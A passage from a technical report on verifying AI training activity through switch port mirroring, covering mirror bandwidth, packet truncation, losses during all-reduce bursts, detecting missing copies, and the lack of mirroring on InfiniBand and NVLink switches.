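Truncating the mirrored packets reduces the volume much further. A RoCE packet with a 4,096-byte payload occupies 4,178 bytes of a link's capacity, counting its headers, checksums and the gap that Ethernet requires between frames. A copy cut to 64 bytes occupies 134 bytes with ERSPAN Type II headers and the same gap, or about 1/31 as much. With a 1,024-byte payload, the original occupies 1,106 bytes and the copy still occupies 134, so the volume falls only about eightfold.

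| At full load | Whole packets | Headers, 4,096-byte payloads | Headers, 1,024-byte payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from 56 ports | 45 Tb/s | 1.4 Tb/s | 5.4 Tb/s |
| Share that fits through 8 ports | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies from 60 ports | 49 Tb/s | 1.5 Tb/s | 5.8 Tb/s |
| Share that fits through 4 ports | 7% | 100% | 55% |
| Ports needed to copy everything | 33 | 2 | 7 |

(These figures assume ERSPAN Type II and count only large data packets. Truncation saves nothing on acknowledgments, which are about 66 bytes long to begin with.)

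The host chooses the payload size and can use it to overload the mirror. With 1,024-byte payloads, headers and gaps take up more of each link, which reduces the host's useful bandwidth by about 5 percent, but a switch with four destinations can no longer copy all the headers. An agreement that relied on truncated copies would therefore need to set a minimum payload size or allow for lost copies.

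A method like LLMPrism can still measure the size of each transfer from 64-byte copies, because the IP header gives the original packet's length. The timing comes from the switch or the collector.

Without the payload, however, the verifier can't re-run any computation or look for gradients in the data. It also loses the checksum at the end of the RoCE packet and most of the header that gives the length and memory address of a remote write, because that header starts at byte 55. A host could imitate the traffic pattern of an approved job while sending different numbers, and the headers alone might not reveal it.

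A verifier could combine the two approaches by sending headers from most ports to some destinations and whole packets from a few ports at a time to the rest. In MLNX-OS, truncation applies to every session on the same destination port, so whole and truncated copies need separate destination ports. Juniper and Cumulus Linux restrict how many sessions or destinations one source port can use. Those limits don't prevent this arrangement, because whole packets include the headers and no source port needs to be in both groups.

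### Can the chip make copies that fast?

The calculations so far count only bits, but a switch chip also has a maximum packet rate, and truncation doesn't reduce the number of packets. Arista and Juniper both rate their 64-port switches at 21.2 billion packets per second. At full load, 56 ports receive about 1.3 billion packets per second with 4,096-byte payloads and 5.1 billion with 1,024-byte payloads. Copying every packet doubles those numbers to 2.7 and 10.1 billion, which are both less than half the rating. Arista's rating assumes that packets average more than 295 bytes. That condition holds even with 1,024-byte payloads, where originals and copies together average about 600 bytes.

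The destination ports are more of a concern. Divided equally, the chip's packet rate gives each port 331 million packets per second, about enough to fill an 800-gigabit port with 295-byte packets. Filling the same port with truncated copies would take 746 million packets per second. Chips usually divide packet processing among several pipelines, each serving a group of ports, so a port may be able to exceed its equal share if the others in its group are less busy. The data sheets give only the chip's total packet rate.

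If destination ports can't exceed their equal share, eight of them can send about 2.7 billion copies per second. That is twice the rate required in the 4,096-byte case but only about half the rate required in the 1,024-byte case. Four ports could send 1.3 billion per second, slightly less than the 1.4 billion packets arriving each second on the other 60 ports even with large payloads. Under that limit, some of the 100-percent entries in the table above would be wrong.

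The manufacturers' documents give little evidence that a switch can mirror all its traffic at once. Hamidi notes that mirrored packets share pipelines with ordinary traffic and compete with it for the chip's resources. For some of its smaller switches (EX2300, EX3400 and EX4300), Juniper warns that mirroring traffic at full line rate is only "best-effort". Neither company nor Arista states how many copies per second its large AI switches can make. The parties to an agreement would have to measure this themselves, by sending numbered packets through the chosen model at full speed and counting the copies.

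### Mirroring a cluster of 8,192 accelerators

Arista's data sheet shows a two-tier network of its 64-port switches that connects 8,192 accelerators. That number fits a standard design in which each 800-gigabit port is split into two 400-gigabit ports. In that design, 128 *leaf* switches connect 64 accelerators each, and 64 *spine* switches connect the leaves to one another.

In such a network, the verifier needs to mirror only the packets arriving on leaf ports connected to the accelerators, because all the accelerators' traffic enters the fabric there. Mirroring the spines instead would involve half as many switches, but would miss any traffic that accelerators exchange through a single leaf.

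Suppose each leaf gives four of its 800-gigabit ports to copies. Of the remaining 60 ports, 30 connect to 60 accelerators and 30 connect to the spines. The network now holds 7,680 accelerators, 512 fewer than before. Losing those connections is probably the largest cost to the host, since it could have used them for paying work. The 128 leaves have 512 mirror ports in total, which at full load can carry whole copies of about 13 percent of what the accelerators send. This share is higher than the 7 percent calculated for a single switch because the verifier no longer copies traffic arriving from the spines.

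Mirroring every packet in full would take about a third of each leaf's ports rather than half. The network would shrink to 5,376 accelerators, and each leaf would need at least 21 mirror destinations, far more than any of these switches allow. At full load, the collectors would have to record about 270 terabytes per second.

Mirroring only the headers is far more manageable. With 4,096-byte payloads, each leaf produces about 0.77 terabits of truncated copies per second, which its four mirror ports can easily carry. Each port would send about 180 million copies per second, well within an equal share of the chip's packet rate. With 1,024-byte payloads, the copies total 2.9 terabits per second. The ports have just enough bandwidth for that, but each would need to send about twice its equal share of the packet rate.

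Even the headers are too much to store for long. At full load with large payloads, the cluster would produce about 92 billion copies per second. Keeping 64 bytes of each would take almost 6 terabytes per second, or half an exabyte per day. As copies arrive, the collectors would need to condense them into flow records like those LLMPrism uses, and keep only a small sample of the copies.

### Production fabric or separate network?

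With ERSPAN, the host can send copies over the same fabric that carries the accelerators' traffic. The host then doesn't have to reserve ports on each leaf, but the collectors need their own connections. Collecting headers from 4,096-byte packets would take about 255 of the 8,192 connections away from accelerators. That is half as many as the four-port design would take, and ERSPAN needs no second set of switches.

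The copies would then compete with the traffic they are supposed to record. Headers add about 3 percent to the traffic if payloads are large and about 12 percent if they are small. If the switches give copies high priority, the copies can delay gradients and slow training. If the copies have low priority, the switches discard them when the fabric is busiest.

Mirroring over the production fabric also makes configuration errors more dangerous. Nvidia warns that sending copies to the interface being monitored causes a "recursive flood", because the switch copies its own copies. Some Juniper switches set up only one of two mirroring sessions if the collectors for both are reachable through the same interface.

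A separate monitoring network avoids this competition once the copies leave the leaf. The simplest version connects each of the 512 mirror ports directly to a collector. To reduce the number of collectors, the host or verifier can add aggregation switches, which combine several lightly used links into one. Hamidi describes using an entire Juniper QFX switch for this. At the time, only 32 of its ports could be used for aggregation, with at most 128 pairings of inputs and outputs.

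If the copies are truncated and the original packets are large, such a switch could serve six leaves, using 24 ports for input and 6 for output. The cluster would need 22 of these switches, and each leaf's copies would go out on one 800-gigabit link. The collector on that link would receive about 700 million copies per second, which probably requires specialized capture hardware. Aggregation wouldn't help with copies of whole packets, because the mirror ports would already be full.

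One commercial product for this purpose is Arista's DANZ Monitoring Fabric. Arista says its controller can automatically set up mirror sessions on the production switches. According to Arista's *DANZ Monitoring Fabric Verified Scale*, recent versions let the operator compare the system's current scale with the scale Arista has tested. A verifier could use that comparison to check whether a monitoring network has exceeded its tested limits.

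For a verifier who needs only a sample, ports that accelerators don't use may be enough. The 7060X6 has two additional 10-gigabit ports. If Arista's software accepts both as mirror destinations, they could carry the truncated headers of about one in every 42 packets that the accelerators on a leaf send at full load, assuming 4,096-byte payloads. The newer 7060XE7 has an additional 100-gigabit port, which could carry about one in 17 on the 128-port version. Both rates are much higher than the one in 1,024 that would be enough to detect a large gradient transfer, and no accelerators would have to be removed to free ports for mirroring.

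An older technique called sFlow needs no mirror destination. The switch samples packets and keeps the first 128 bytes of each. Its processor packages these samples into records and sends them to up to four collectors. Hamidi points out that the internal link to the processor has limited bandwidth, so at large scale some samples never reach it and the statistics become less accurate.

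## What happens to the copies during an all-reduce burst?

During an all-reduce, accelerators often send at the full speed of their links. If several of those links are mirrored to one port, the switch makes copies faster than that port can transmit them, which is called *oversubscription*. A switch can buffer the excess for about a millisecond, but an all-reduce can last hundreds of times longer.

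### How much each accelerator sends

A common way to do an all-reduce is to arrange the accelerators in a ring, where each sends only to the next. Suppose there are four, and each divides its gradient into four chunks. In each of the first three rounds, every accelerator sends one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on in the next round. Each accelerator then has the complete sum for one chunk. Three more rounds carry the finished chunks around the ring until every accelerator has all four. By then each has sent six chunks, or 1.5 times the size of its gradient.

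With N accelerators and a gradient of G bytes, there are N − 1 rounds of adding and N − 1 rounds of passing on the results. Each accelerator sends G/N bytes per round, so in total it sends

2(N − 1)/N · G

Each link carries G in a ring of two accelerators, 1.75 G in a ring of eight, and almost exactly 2 G in a ring of a thousand. The load on a mirror at one leaf switch is therefore about the same whether the ring has a hundred members or ten thousand.

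The formula covers only the gradient data. *The Life of a Token* treats such estimates as a baseline, because real traffic also includes headers, control packets and retransmissions. For large messages under good conditions, the protocol overhead is often only a few percent. Accelerators can send less over the fabric than the formula's estimate, for example by first summing their gradients within each server over NVLink.

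### Bursts in real clusters

In 2024, Gangidi and colleagues described two clusters of 24,000 GPUs that Meta used for its Llama 3 models, one with RoCE and one with InfiniBand. According to *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026), which discusses their account, all-reduces and similar operations produced a small number of large, synchronized flows. Switches commonly choose among parallel paths by hashing packet headers, which spreads the load well only when there are many small, independent flows. When there are a few large ones, the hash can send several down the same path and overload it. A verifier who mirrored the links between switches could therefore find some mirror ports overloaded while others had spare capacity.

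More recent measurements show that the load can swing widely within seconds and that an operator can easily miss the peaks. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes an Ethernet cluster used to develop language models. During one job, traffic between a group of leaf switches and their servers ranged from 254.5 to 626.9 gigabytes per second within a few seconds, though this included some traffic from a smaller job on the same switches. The cluster's telemetry had a 60-second resolution, and the paper warns that it may understate the peaks because it smooths out bursts shorter than a second. *The Power of Indirection* (2026), which tests a new switch design by training a language model, measures link use every 10 milliseconds. Even that may be too coarse, because an overloaded mirror port can fill a switch's buffer in about one millisecond.

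The bursts are also repetitive. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzes a real trace of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 Nvidia A100s. The trace contained 65,870 cases of flows competing for the same links, but only 1,488 distinct patterns. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) likewise calls training traffic "highly bursty and structured". Repetition gives a verifier many chances to observe the same exchange. But a mirror that overflows at one point in a training step will probably overflow at the same point in the next, so more recording won't necessarily fill the gaps.

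### One training step on four mirrored links

Suppose that 16 accelerators split one copy of an 80-billion-parameter model evenly. At two bytes per value, each has a 10-gigabyte gradient. In a large ring, each sends about 20 gigabytes per all-reduce. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the burst lasts 0.4 seconds. Suppose also that a training step takes 2 seconds and the accelerators send nothing for the other 1.6 seconds. A switch mirrors the packets arriving on four such links to one 400-gigabit port.

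On average, the copies fit through the mirror port, which can transmit 400 gigabits per second. The four links together deliver 80 gigabytes every 2 seconds, or 320 gigabits per second.

During the burst, however, the switch makes 200 gigabytes of copies per second and the port can transmit only 50. The other 150 go into the buffer. Arista's 64-port 7060X6 has 165 megabytes of buffer, which would fill in 1.1 milliseconds. For the remaining 399 milliseconds, the switch can keep only one copy in four, so it discards almost 60 of the burst's 80 gigabytes of copies. To avoid any loss, the buffer would have to be about 360 times as large.

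A real switch would probably start discarding copies even sooner, because its ports share the buffer and one port usually can't take all of it. *Planck* (Rasley, Stephens et al., 2014) describes an older Broadcom chip with 9 megabytes of buffer, of which one congested port could use up to 4. At the same proportion, the mirror port in this example could use up to 73 megabytes, which would fill in half a millisecond.

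The mirror port transmits 20 gigabytes in each 2-second step, which is 20 percent of its capacity. An engineer who checked its average utilization would conclude that it had plenty of room, even though the switch was discarding three out of every four copies.

If the accelerators send some of their gradients while still computing, the burst lasts longer and has a lower data rate. The table shows what happens to the same 80 gigabytes of copies at different burst lengths.

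| Length of burst | Rate of copying | Time to fill 165 MB | Copies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 1,600 Gb/s | 1.1 ms | 75% |
| 0.8 s | 800 Gb/s | 3.3 ms | 50% |
| 1.2 s | 533 Gb/s | 9.9 ms | 25% |
| 1.6 s | 400 Gb/s | Never | None |

The mirror could keep up only if the host spread its communication over at least four-fifths of the step. A bigger buffer would only slightly delay the loss of copies, so a verifier has to plan for the peak load instead of the average.

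One way to do that is to truncate each copy to its headers. With 4,096-byte payloads, this reduces the peak from 1,600 gigabits per second to about 52, which the port can easily carry. Another way is to give each monitored link its own mirror port, though this uses more of the few mirror destinations the switch supports. With basic SPAN, this works if both ports have the same speed. With ERSPAN, the extra headers add about 240 megabytes over 0.4 seconds at full speed. That is more than the whole buffer can hold, so the mirror could still lose a few copies in every thousand.

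### Discard the copies or pause the accelerators?

Nvidia's MLNX-OS lets the operator choose what the switch does when a mirror port is congested. By default, the switch discards the excess copies, and the original packets continue as normal. With the other setting, "pause-excessive-frames", the switch uses flow control to slow traffic from the source ports. Nvidia says the operator must also enable flow control on all those ports, and the setting applies to every session sharing the mirror port.

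Pausing could give the verifier a complete record, but it slows the host's training. In the example, the four links would have to share the mirror port's 400 gigabits per second, so each could send at only 100. The all-reduce would take 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4, and the training step 3.2 seconds instead of 2. This could slow the whole job by the same amount, because every other accelerator in the ring would have to wait for these four. Pause frames can also delay unrelated traffic. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* points out that RoCE's flow control stops all traffic in a priority class, including traffic that isn't contributing to the congestion.

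A host is unlikely to accept this all the time, but it might for short recording periods. Recording for ten minutes a day would delay its training by less than four minutes. But the host would know when the recording started, and the timing of the traffic would no longer be normal.

Discarding copies is supposed to protect the original traffic, but the protection depends on the configuration. In MLNX-OS, if the operator turns off best-effort mode, the switch doesn't discard excess copies, which can then fill the buffer and cause the loss of original packets. Nvidia warns in the Cumulus Linux manual that an oversubscribed mirror destination might deplete the buffers that ordinary traffic uses. It advises caution whenever the combined speed of the source ports exceeds the speed of the destination, and in the example it is four times as high.

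Rasley and colleagues measured this side effect on their 10-gigabit switch. They congested one to nine output ports by having two servers send to each at full speed, and compared the results with mirroring on and off. Mirroring increased the loss of original packets, but average loss stayed below 0.12 percent and typical throughput didn't change. Median delay fell, because copies took up buffer space where original packets would otherwise have waited.

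Those results are for TCP, which tolerates occasional packet loss better than RoCE does. A host could reasonably ask for a similar test with its own training traffic before agreeing to an oversubscribed mirror.

The risk is greater if ERSPAN copies travel over links that are already carrying heavy gradient traffic. *The Observer Effect in Computer Networks* (2024) demonstrates a similar effect with in-band telemetry, which adds measurement data to the packets themselves. With the same amount of user traffic, a monitored flow lost more packets than an unmonitored one. When a link is nearly full, even a little extra traffic can cause more drops.

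### Experiments with mirrored traffic

In *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring* (2007), Zhang and Moore compared a mirror directly with an optical splitter. They joined two switches with a 1-gigabit fiber link and put a splitter on it. One of the switches also mirrored both directions of the link to another 1-gigabit port. Capture cards with synchronized clocks recorded both sets of packets, and the researchers looked for each packet from the splitter in the mirror's record. They tested one Cisco and one HP switch, using full-size packets, minimum-size packets and a recording of real university traffic.

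In the tests with full-size packets and real traffic, the mirror lost no copies when the load was 60 to 70 percent of the mirror port's capacity. In the overload test with full-size packets, the Cisco switch lost 26.7 percent of the copies and the HP switch lost 27.0 percent. Zhang and Moore give the load in the Cisco test as about 1,360 megabits per second. A port that transmits 1,000 megabits per second has to lose 26.5 percent of that load, which is close to the measured loss.

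The other overload results are harder to explain. Zhang and Moore describe the load as 130 to 140 percent in all three cases, but in the other two tests the mirrors lost less than 0.01 percent of the real traffic and none of the minimum-size packets. They suggest that small packets don't easily overflow the buffer. That can't be the whole explanation, because an overload of 30 percent for five minutes would produce about 11 gigabytes of excess copies, more than any switch of that kind could have stored. The average load in these two tests was probably below the port's capacity, so the low loss rates don't show that a mirror can handle a long overload.

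The mirror also changed the order and timing of the packets. On the Cisco switch, 21 percent of full-size packets were out of order at the lower load and 39 percent at the higher one. Almost all of this reordering came from merging the link's two directions into one stream. Within a single direction, at most about one full-size packet in 80,000 was out of order, although the rate was much higher for minimum-size packets in one test. Mirroring only ingress traffic should therefore avoid most reordering of packets from the same link.

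Under overload, copies on the Cisco switch arrived about 2.4 milliseconds late on average. Rasley and colleagues found a median delay of about 3.5 milliseconds on a 10-gigabit switch and just over 6 on a 1-gigabit switch. Faster ports don't necessarily shorten the delay, because newer switches also have larger buffers. A 400-gigabit port would need 3.3 milliseconds to empty a full 165-megabyte buffer. A delay of that length would add an error of less than 0.2 percent when a verifier measures two-second training steps. It would be a serious problem only for someone trying to reconstruct the order of events within an all-reduce.

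Rasley and colleagues deliberately overloaded their mirrors. To detect congestion within milliseconds, they mirrored many ports to one and treated the packets that got through as a sample. When 13 full-speed flows shared the mirror port, more than 96 percent of the runs of consecutive packets from one flow were no longer than one full-size packet, so the switch was taking packets from all the flows in turn. Neither of the two switch models they tested persistently ignored particular flows, which is encouraging for a verifier who wants to know which accelerators are communicating. But the researchers found no clear way to predict what fraction of each flow got through.

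Losses can be tiny if the operator limits the number of copies in advance. In *Packet-Level Telemetry in Large Datacenter Networks*, Zhu, Kang and colleagues (2015) describe Everflow, which Microsoft used to find faults in its data centers. They calculated that in a network carrying 100 terabits per second, mirroring every packet at every switch would produce 32 terabits of copies per second, even with each copy cut to 64 bytes. Everflow instead mirrors packets that match certain rules, plus a sample such as one in 1,024. Only about 0.001 percent of its copies were lost.

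The collector can also lose copies that the switch has delivered. A server running the monitoring software *AMON* (2015) lost less than 1.5 percent of the packets mirrored from four 10-gigabit ports at a busy internet exchange point. In a laboratory test with 64-byte frames at 10 gigabits per second, the server processed about 12 million packets per second and lost 18 percent. It lost none when the payloads were 96 bytes or more. Collectors have become faster since then, but the result shows that truncated copies can still overwhelm a collector.

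These experiments used ports far slower than those in a modern AI fabric, and newer chips may share their buffers differently. An agreement would need new tests on the switches it covers, with bursts as long as those in real training. But a long enough overload has much the same result on any switch, because a port can't transmit faster than its rated speed.

### How can a collector tell that copies are missing?

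A *silent drop* happens when a copy is lost and nothing the collector receives shows the loss. Whether a drop is silent depends on which numbers the copies carry and where in the switch the loss happens.

If the collector receives ERSPAN Type II copies numbered 1,000 and 1,004 and nothing in between, three are missing. It should wait briefly before counting them as lost, because copies can arrive out of order. At the example's peak rate of 48 million copies per second, the sequence number returns to zero after about 90 seconds, so a longer interruption would make the count of missing copies ambiguous.

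This check works only if the switch numbers the copies before it discards any. If it numbers them afterwards, as they leave the mirror port, the sequence has no gaps even when the switch has discarded copies because its buffer was full. Foschiano and colleagues specify that the number goes up with each packet in a session, but not where in the chip this happens. A verifier can find out by deliberately overloading a mirror port and looking for gaps.

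Some switches that use ERSPAN Type II put another small counter in the copy's outer IP header. Six bits of the identification field identify the part of the switch that made the copy, and the other 10 hold a number that increases with each copy. That number repeats after 1,024 copies, so a long gap in the copies can go undetected.

The sending network card assigns RoCE sequence numbers before the packets reach the switch, so these numbers can reveal missing copies even if the ERSPAN numbers are absent or show no gaps. On a reliable connection, the sender must resend any packet that fails to arrive. If the switch mirrors everything coming in from an accelerator's link, every RoCE number on that connection should appear in the copies at least once. If a number never appears, its copy was almost certainly lost.

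On links between switches, a gap in the sequence numbers is harder to interpret, because the missing packets may have taken a different path. A repeated number also doesn't prove that the network dropped the first packet. *RDMACell* (2026) notes that when packets arrive out of order, the receiving card treats this as a loss and triggers a retransmission.

RoCE packet sequence numbers have only 24 bits. A connection that used a whole 400-gigabit link with 4,096-byte payloads would go through all of them in about 1.4 seconds, so the collector needs to receive copies from it more often than that. The collector also can't detect a connection if all of its copies are missing. If the last copies of a burst are missing, it can detect the gap only when the connection sends again.

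The switch's port counters offer a separate check that, unlike gaps in the sequence numbers, can distinguish copies lost inside the switch from those lost later. MLNX-OS keeps statistics for the mirror port as it does for any other port. The number of copies lost inside the switch is the number of packets that arrived on the source ports minus the number that the mirror port transmitted. The number lost later is the number that the mirror port transmitted minus the number that the collector recorded.

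Reading the counters at slightly different times introduces errors. At the example's peak rate, a difference of one millisecond is 48,000 packets, although this matters little in totals collected over several minutes. The source counters may also include packets that the switch doesn't mirror, such as pause frames on Nvidia's switches. (Zhu and colleagues set up a mirroring rule for the type of frame that includes them, so some other switches may be able to copy them.)

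Port counters can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues investigated a switch that discarded every packet addressed to one server because of a corrupted forwarding entry, without recording the drops in any counter. They located the fault by comparing Everflow's copies of the same packets from several switches. Everflow uses the same comparison to find missing copies. If a packet's route goes through switches A and B, and the collector has a copy only from B, then A's copy is missing.

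This comparison requires both switches to copy the same packets. Everflow selects packets by bits in the IP identification field, so every switch makes the same choice. This is a weakness for a treaty because the sender writes this field and could keep certain packets out of the sample.

All these checks are for accidental loss. A host that deliberately leaves out copies could also falsify the counters or the ERSPAN numbers.

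### Why missing peaks distort the record

A small random sample can give a better estimate of training traffic than many more copies from an overloaded mirror. In the example, the four links carry about 19 million packets in each training step. If the switch copies each packet with probability 1/1,024, the collector receives about 18,700 packets, and multiplying that count by 1,024 gives an estimate of the total. Rasley and colleagues cite a standard formula that puts the error of such an estimate at approximately 196/√s percent for s samples, or 1.4 percent here.

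The overloaded mirror delivers about 4.8 million copies, more than 250 times as many. But a verifier who treats them as a complete record will underestimate the traffic by 75 percent. Observing for longer doesn't reduce this error, because the mirror loses the same share of every burst.

Knowing the overall loss rate isn't enough to correct the estimate. Suppose the four links also carry 8 gigabytes of other traffic in each step, all of it between the bursts. The mirror copies all of that but only 20 of the 80 gigabytes of training traffic, so the collector receives 28 of 88 gigabytes. If the verifier scales everything up by 88/28, it gets 63 gigabytes of training traffic and 25 of other traffic. The total is right, but the estimate for other traffic is about three times the true figure and the estimate for training is 21 percent too low, which is the worst direction of error for a verifier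 looking for hidden training.

The verifier can fix this by correcting each short interval separately. If the sequence numbers show that three in four copies are missing during the burst and none between bursts, multiplying only the burst traffic by four gives the right answer. This assumes that the losses within each interval affect all flows about equally. Tests by Rasley and colleagues suggest that this is roughly true on the switches they used, but they didn't find a rule that guarantees it.

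A verifier could use RoCE sequence numbers to estimate a connection's speed without knowing the loss rate. Rasley and colleagues did this for TCP by taking two copies that got through, subtracting one sequence number from the other and dividing by the time between them. The result was within about 3 percent of the true speed, and the error didn't grow as they increased the overload. RoCE sequence numbers count packets instead of bytes, so a verifier would also have to multiply by the average packet size. Rasley and colleagues expect this to work without much loss of accuracy, but they didn't test it on RoCE.

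Random samples also have to fit through the mirror port at the peak. In the example, the switch could copy one packet in five at random, for a peak of 320 gigabits per second. If it copied one in two, the buffer would overflow and the sample would no longer be random. The limit can be far lower with sFlow. One switch that Rasley and colleagues used could send only about 300 sFlow samples per second. They recommend that future switches adjust the sampling rate to keep the number of samples steady. A verifier could use such a switch only if it reported the rate along with the samples.

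Even an overloaded mirror preserves the timing of training bursts. The collector would record the port transmitting at full speed for about 0.4 seconds, going silent, and starting again 2 seconds after the previous burst began. The peak data rate is wrong, but the start, end and spacing of the bursts are accurate to within a few milliseconds. A method that recognizes training by its regular steps might therefore still work, but a limit on how much data accelerators may exchange would be much easier to break unnoticed.

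None of these corrections can restore the contents of the missing packets. If each copy has an independent one-in-four chance of getting through, a four-packet message arrives complete 0.4 percent of the time, and a hundred-packet message practically never does. Baker and colleagues' plan to re-run sampled computations therefore requires a mirror that can carry every packet at the burst's peak, even if it covers only one link at a time.

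## Can InfiniBand and NVLink switches be mirrored?

Mirroring may not be available at all on InfiniBand, the main alternative to Ethernet for AI fabrics. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How to configure Port mirroring on MQM9700 Switch*, a user asked how to copy the data entering one port to another port on the MQM9700, an InfiniBand switch with Nvidia's Quantum-2 chip and 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second. Nvidia's technical support replied that port mirroring isn't possible on InfiniBand switches, "per design and Infiniband Specification", and works only on Ethernet devices.

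That answer seems to conflict with older documents. Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020, advertised port mirroring on InfiniBand products for more than a decade.

### What the older documents list

Mellanox listed "programmable port mirroring" in the data sheet for InfiniScale III, its third generation of InfiniBand switch chips. Its 2008 brief for the next generation, InfiniScale IV, also lists mirroring, as does Mellanox's *IS5600 648-port 20 and 40Gb/s InfiniBand Chassis Switch* (2010), which describes a complete switch rather than a chip. Mellanox (2018) listed it for Switch-IB 2, a 100-gigabit chip. Nvidia (2020) advertised mirroring, sFlow and "congestion based mirroring" in its brief for Quantum, the chip one generation before the one in the MQM9700.

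Nvidia's support staff didn't cite a clause of the InfiniBand Trade Association's specification. An outright ban is unlikely, because the older briefs describe chips with mirroring as compliant with versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The InfiniScale IV brief lists compliance with the specification under "InfiniBand" and port mirroring under "Enhanced InfiniBand", so mirroring was probably Mellanox's own addition, which the specification neither required nor prohibited. The MQM9700 complies with version 1.5, which could be stricter, but Nvidia more likely chose not to offer mirroring.

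A chip can also have a function that isn't available on the finished switch. In *Physical Loopbacks on IB switches*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, someone replied that the SB7700, a 100-gigabit InfiniBand switch, doesn't support mirroring. The SB7700 runs at the same speed as Switch-IB 2, though it may not contain that chip.

Resellers' specifications don't establish whether InfiniBand switches can mirror ports. The server manufacturer HPE lists "Port Mirroring" for its Quantum switches on a page last revised in September 2026, but it may have copied the chip's feature list. HPE lists no mirroring for the MQM9700. That omission means little, because the same page also leaves out adaptive routing, which the switch has according to Lenovo Press' *NVIDIA Quantum InfiniBand Switches* (2026).

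The port mirroring chapter in Nvidia's MLNX-OS manual does not show that InfiniBand switches can mirror traffic, although Nvidia describes MLNX-OS as the operating system for those switches. The chapter gives session limits only for Spectrum chips, which are Ethernet chips, and all its examples use Ethernet ports. The newest InfiniBand switches, the 800-gigabit Quantum-X800 series, run a different operating system called NVOS. The monitoring and diagnostics chapter of the NVOS manual covers health checks, logs, link tests, events and statistics, but has no section on mirroring.

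A verifier should therefore assume that current InfiniBand switches can't mirror traffic unless Nvidia demonstrates otherwise. It would still be worth asking Nvidia whether the Quantum-2 and Quantum-X800 chips inherited the function from Quantum. If they did, Nvidia could perhaps turn it on with a software update, which would be far cheaper than designing a new chip. The published briefs don't show how many sessions such a chip would support or what format the copies would have. ERSPAN in its usual form wouldn't work, because an InfiniBand port doesn't send Ethernet frames.

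### Credits and the subnet manager

InfiniBand avoids packet loss differently from Ethernet. On each link, the receiving device reports its free buffer space in units called credits. Each packet uses up credits, and when the sender has none left, it waits until the receiver frees some buffer space and issues more. So an InfiniBand switch never has to discard a packet because its buffer is full, although it can still discard damaged ones. With Ethernet pause frames, by contrast, the sender may transmit until it is told to stop.

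The credit rules make an overloaded mirror port harder to handle. An Ethernet switch normally discards the excess copies, but an InfiniBand switch that applied the credit rules to copies would have to keep them. Once the mirror port's queue was full, the switch would have to stop issuing credits to the accelerators, which would slow their training. The switch could instead exempt copies from the rules and discard the excess, as Ethernet does. Nvidia's support staff may have had this problem in mind when they wrote "per design", but they didn't elaborate.

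Routing is centralized as well. A program called the subnet manager finds every device on the network, gives each port an address and fills in every switch's forwarding table. According to Lenovo Press, an InfiniBand network can't operate without one. The MQM9700 has a subnet manager built in, while the Quantum-X800 switches need one running elsewhere.

The subnet manager is useful to a verifier because it must keep a record of every machine on its network. A server can't exchange gradients with other servers until the manager assigns it an address. The verifier could compare the manager's list with the host's declaration and with the machines that inspectors count on the floor.

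However, the list covers only one subnet. Mellanox's IS5600 can divide its ports among up to six subnets and reassign them while running, and Switch-IB 2 allows up to eight partitions. A host could show the verifier a complete list for one subnet while other ports on the same switches served another, so the verifier would need to account for every connected port on every switch.

InfiniBand switches can also take part in the all-reduce. With Nvidia's SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), accelerators send their gradients to the switch, which adds them up and returns the result. In a ring all-reduce across many accelerators, each accelerator sends almost twice the size of its gradient. With SHARP it sends the gradient only once, so a verifier who didn't know that SHARP was on could underestimate the amount of training by half. SHARP also makes it harder to compare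 packets from different switches, because the packets that leave a switch can contain sums that no accelerator sent.

### Counters, network records and captures on servers

Without mirroring, the easiest data to get from an InfiniBand switch are its port counters, which keep running totals of the traffic through each port. In *LDMS Monitoring of EDR InfiniBand Networks*, Allan, Aguilar and colleagues describe a tool that collects these counters up to once per second, though they were still testing it at large scale. Nvidia's *gNMI Streaming* describes a service, built into current switches, that exports counters to an outside computer.

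Unlike an overloaded mirror, a counter doesn't miss traffic during a burst. If an accelerator sends 20 gigabytes in each 2-second training step, its port counter will go up by 36 terabytes in an hour, however unevenly the traffic arrives. A verifier could therefore use counters to check a limit on how much data accelerators exchange.

Counters are much worse at showing the rhythm of training. One reading per second is barely enough to follow 2-second steps, and with shorter steps it can be misleading. If a step takes 1.2 seconds, the readings repeat every 6 seconds, and a verifier could mistake that for the length of the step. Counters also don't show which machines communicated or what they sent. The subnet manager's forwarding tables can narrow down the possible routes, but adaptive routing lets switches choose among several paths, so the tables don't show which one a given packet took.

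The host controls both kinds of data. Its administrators can switch Nvidia's counter export on or off with one command. Many hosts manage their InfiniBand networks with Nvidia's Unified Fabric Manager, which runs on a server and can store a history of network events. According to HPE, it can also shut down ports, reset switches and install new firmware, so a verifier who wanted the records would need read-only access. The verifier would still be relying on a server that the host runs.

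Some tools combine switch data with data from the accelerators' own servers. Ohio State University's *OSU INAM Features and Visualization Capabilities* describes a monitor that queries the subnet management system and can break down traffic by job and process. Programs on the servers have to use a communication library called MVAPICH2-X for the monitor to get that extra detail, and a host could run an undeclared job with a different library.

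Capturing packets on the servers would reveal more, but ordinary tools don't work there because they rely on the operating system handling each packet, and InfiniBand traffic bypasses it. *InfiniBand Network Monitoring* (Hintze, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, looked for a way around this. Hintze tried capturing packets on a 100-gigabit RoCE test network, both on the server and on a BlueField, a Mellanox network card with its own processor.

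He concluded that common tools could monitor the traffic this way without unnecessary loss of performance. But the solution amounts to replacing InfiniBand's links with Ethernet, so it wouldn't help a verifier inspect an InfiniBand cluster that the host wants to keep as it is. It does suggest that traffic could be captured on the network cards. A verifier could in principle supply these cards and restrict who may change their software, whereas the host controls everything that runs on its servers' main processors.

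### NVLink switches and the "tapswitch"

NVLink traffic inside a rack, which crosses copper links and Nvidia's NVSwitch chips, is the hardest to copy. nacicankaya explains that the newest copper links run at 224 gigabits per second per lane and can lose up to 45 decibels, so that only about one part in 30,000 of the signal's power arrives. The receiver already needs elaborate processing to recover the data, and a simple splitter on the wire would weaken the signal further.

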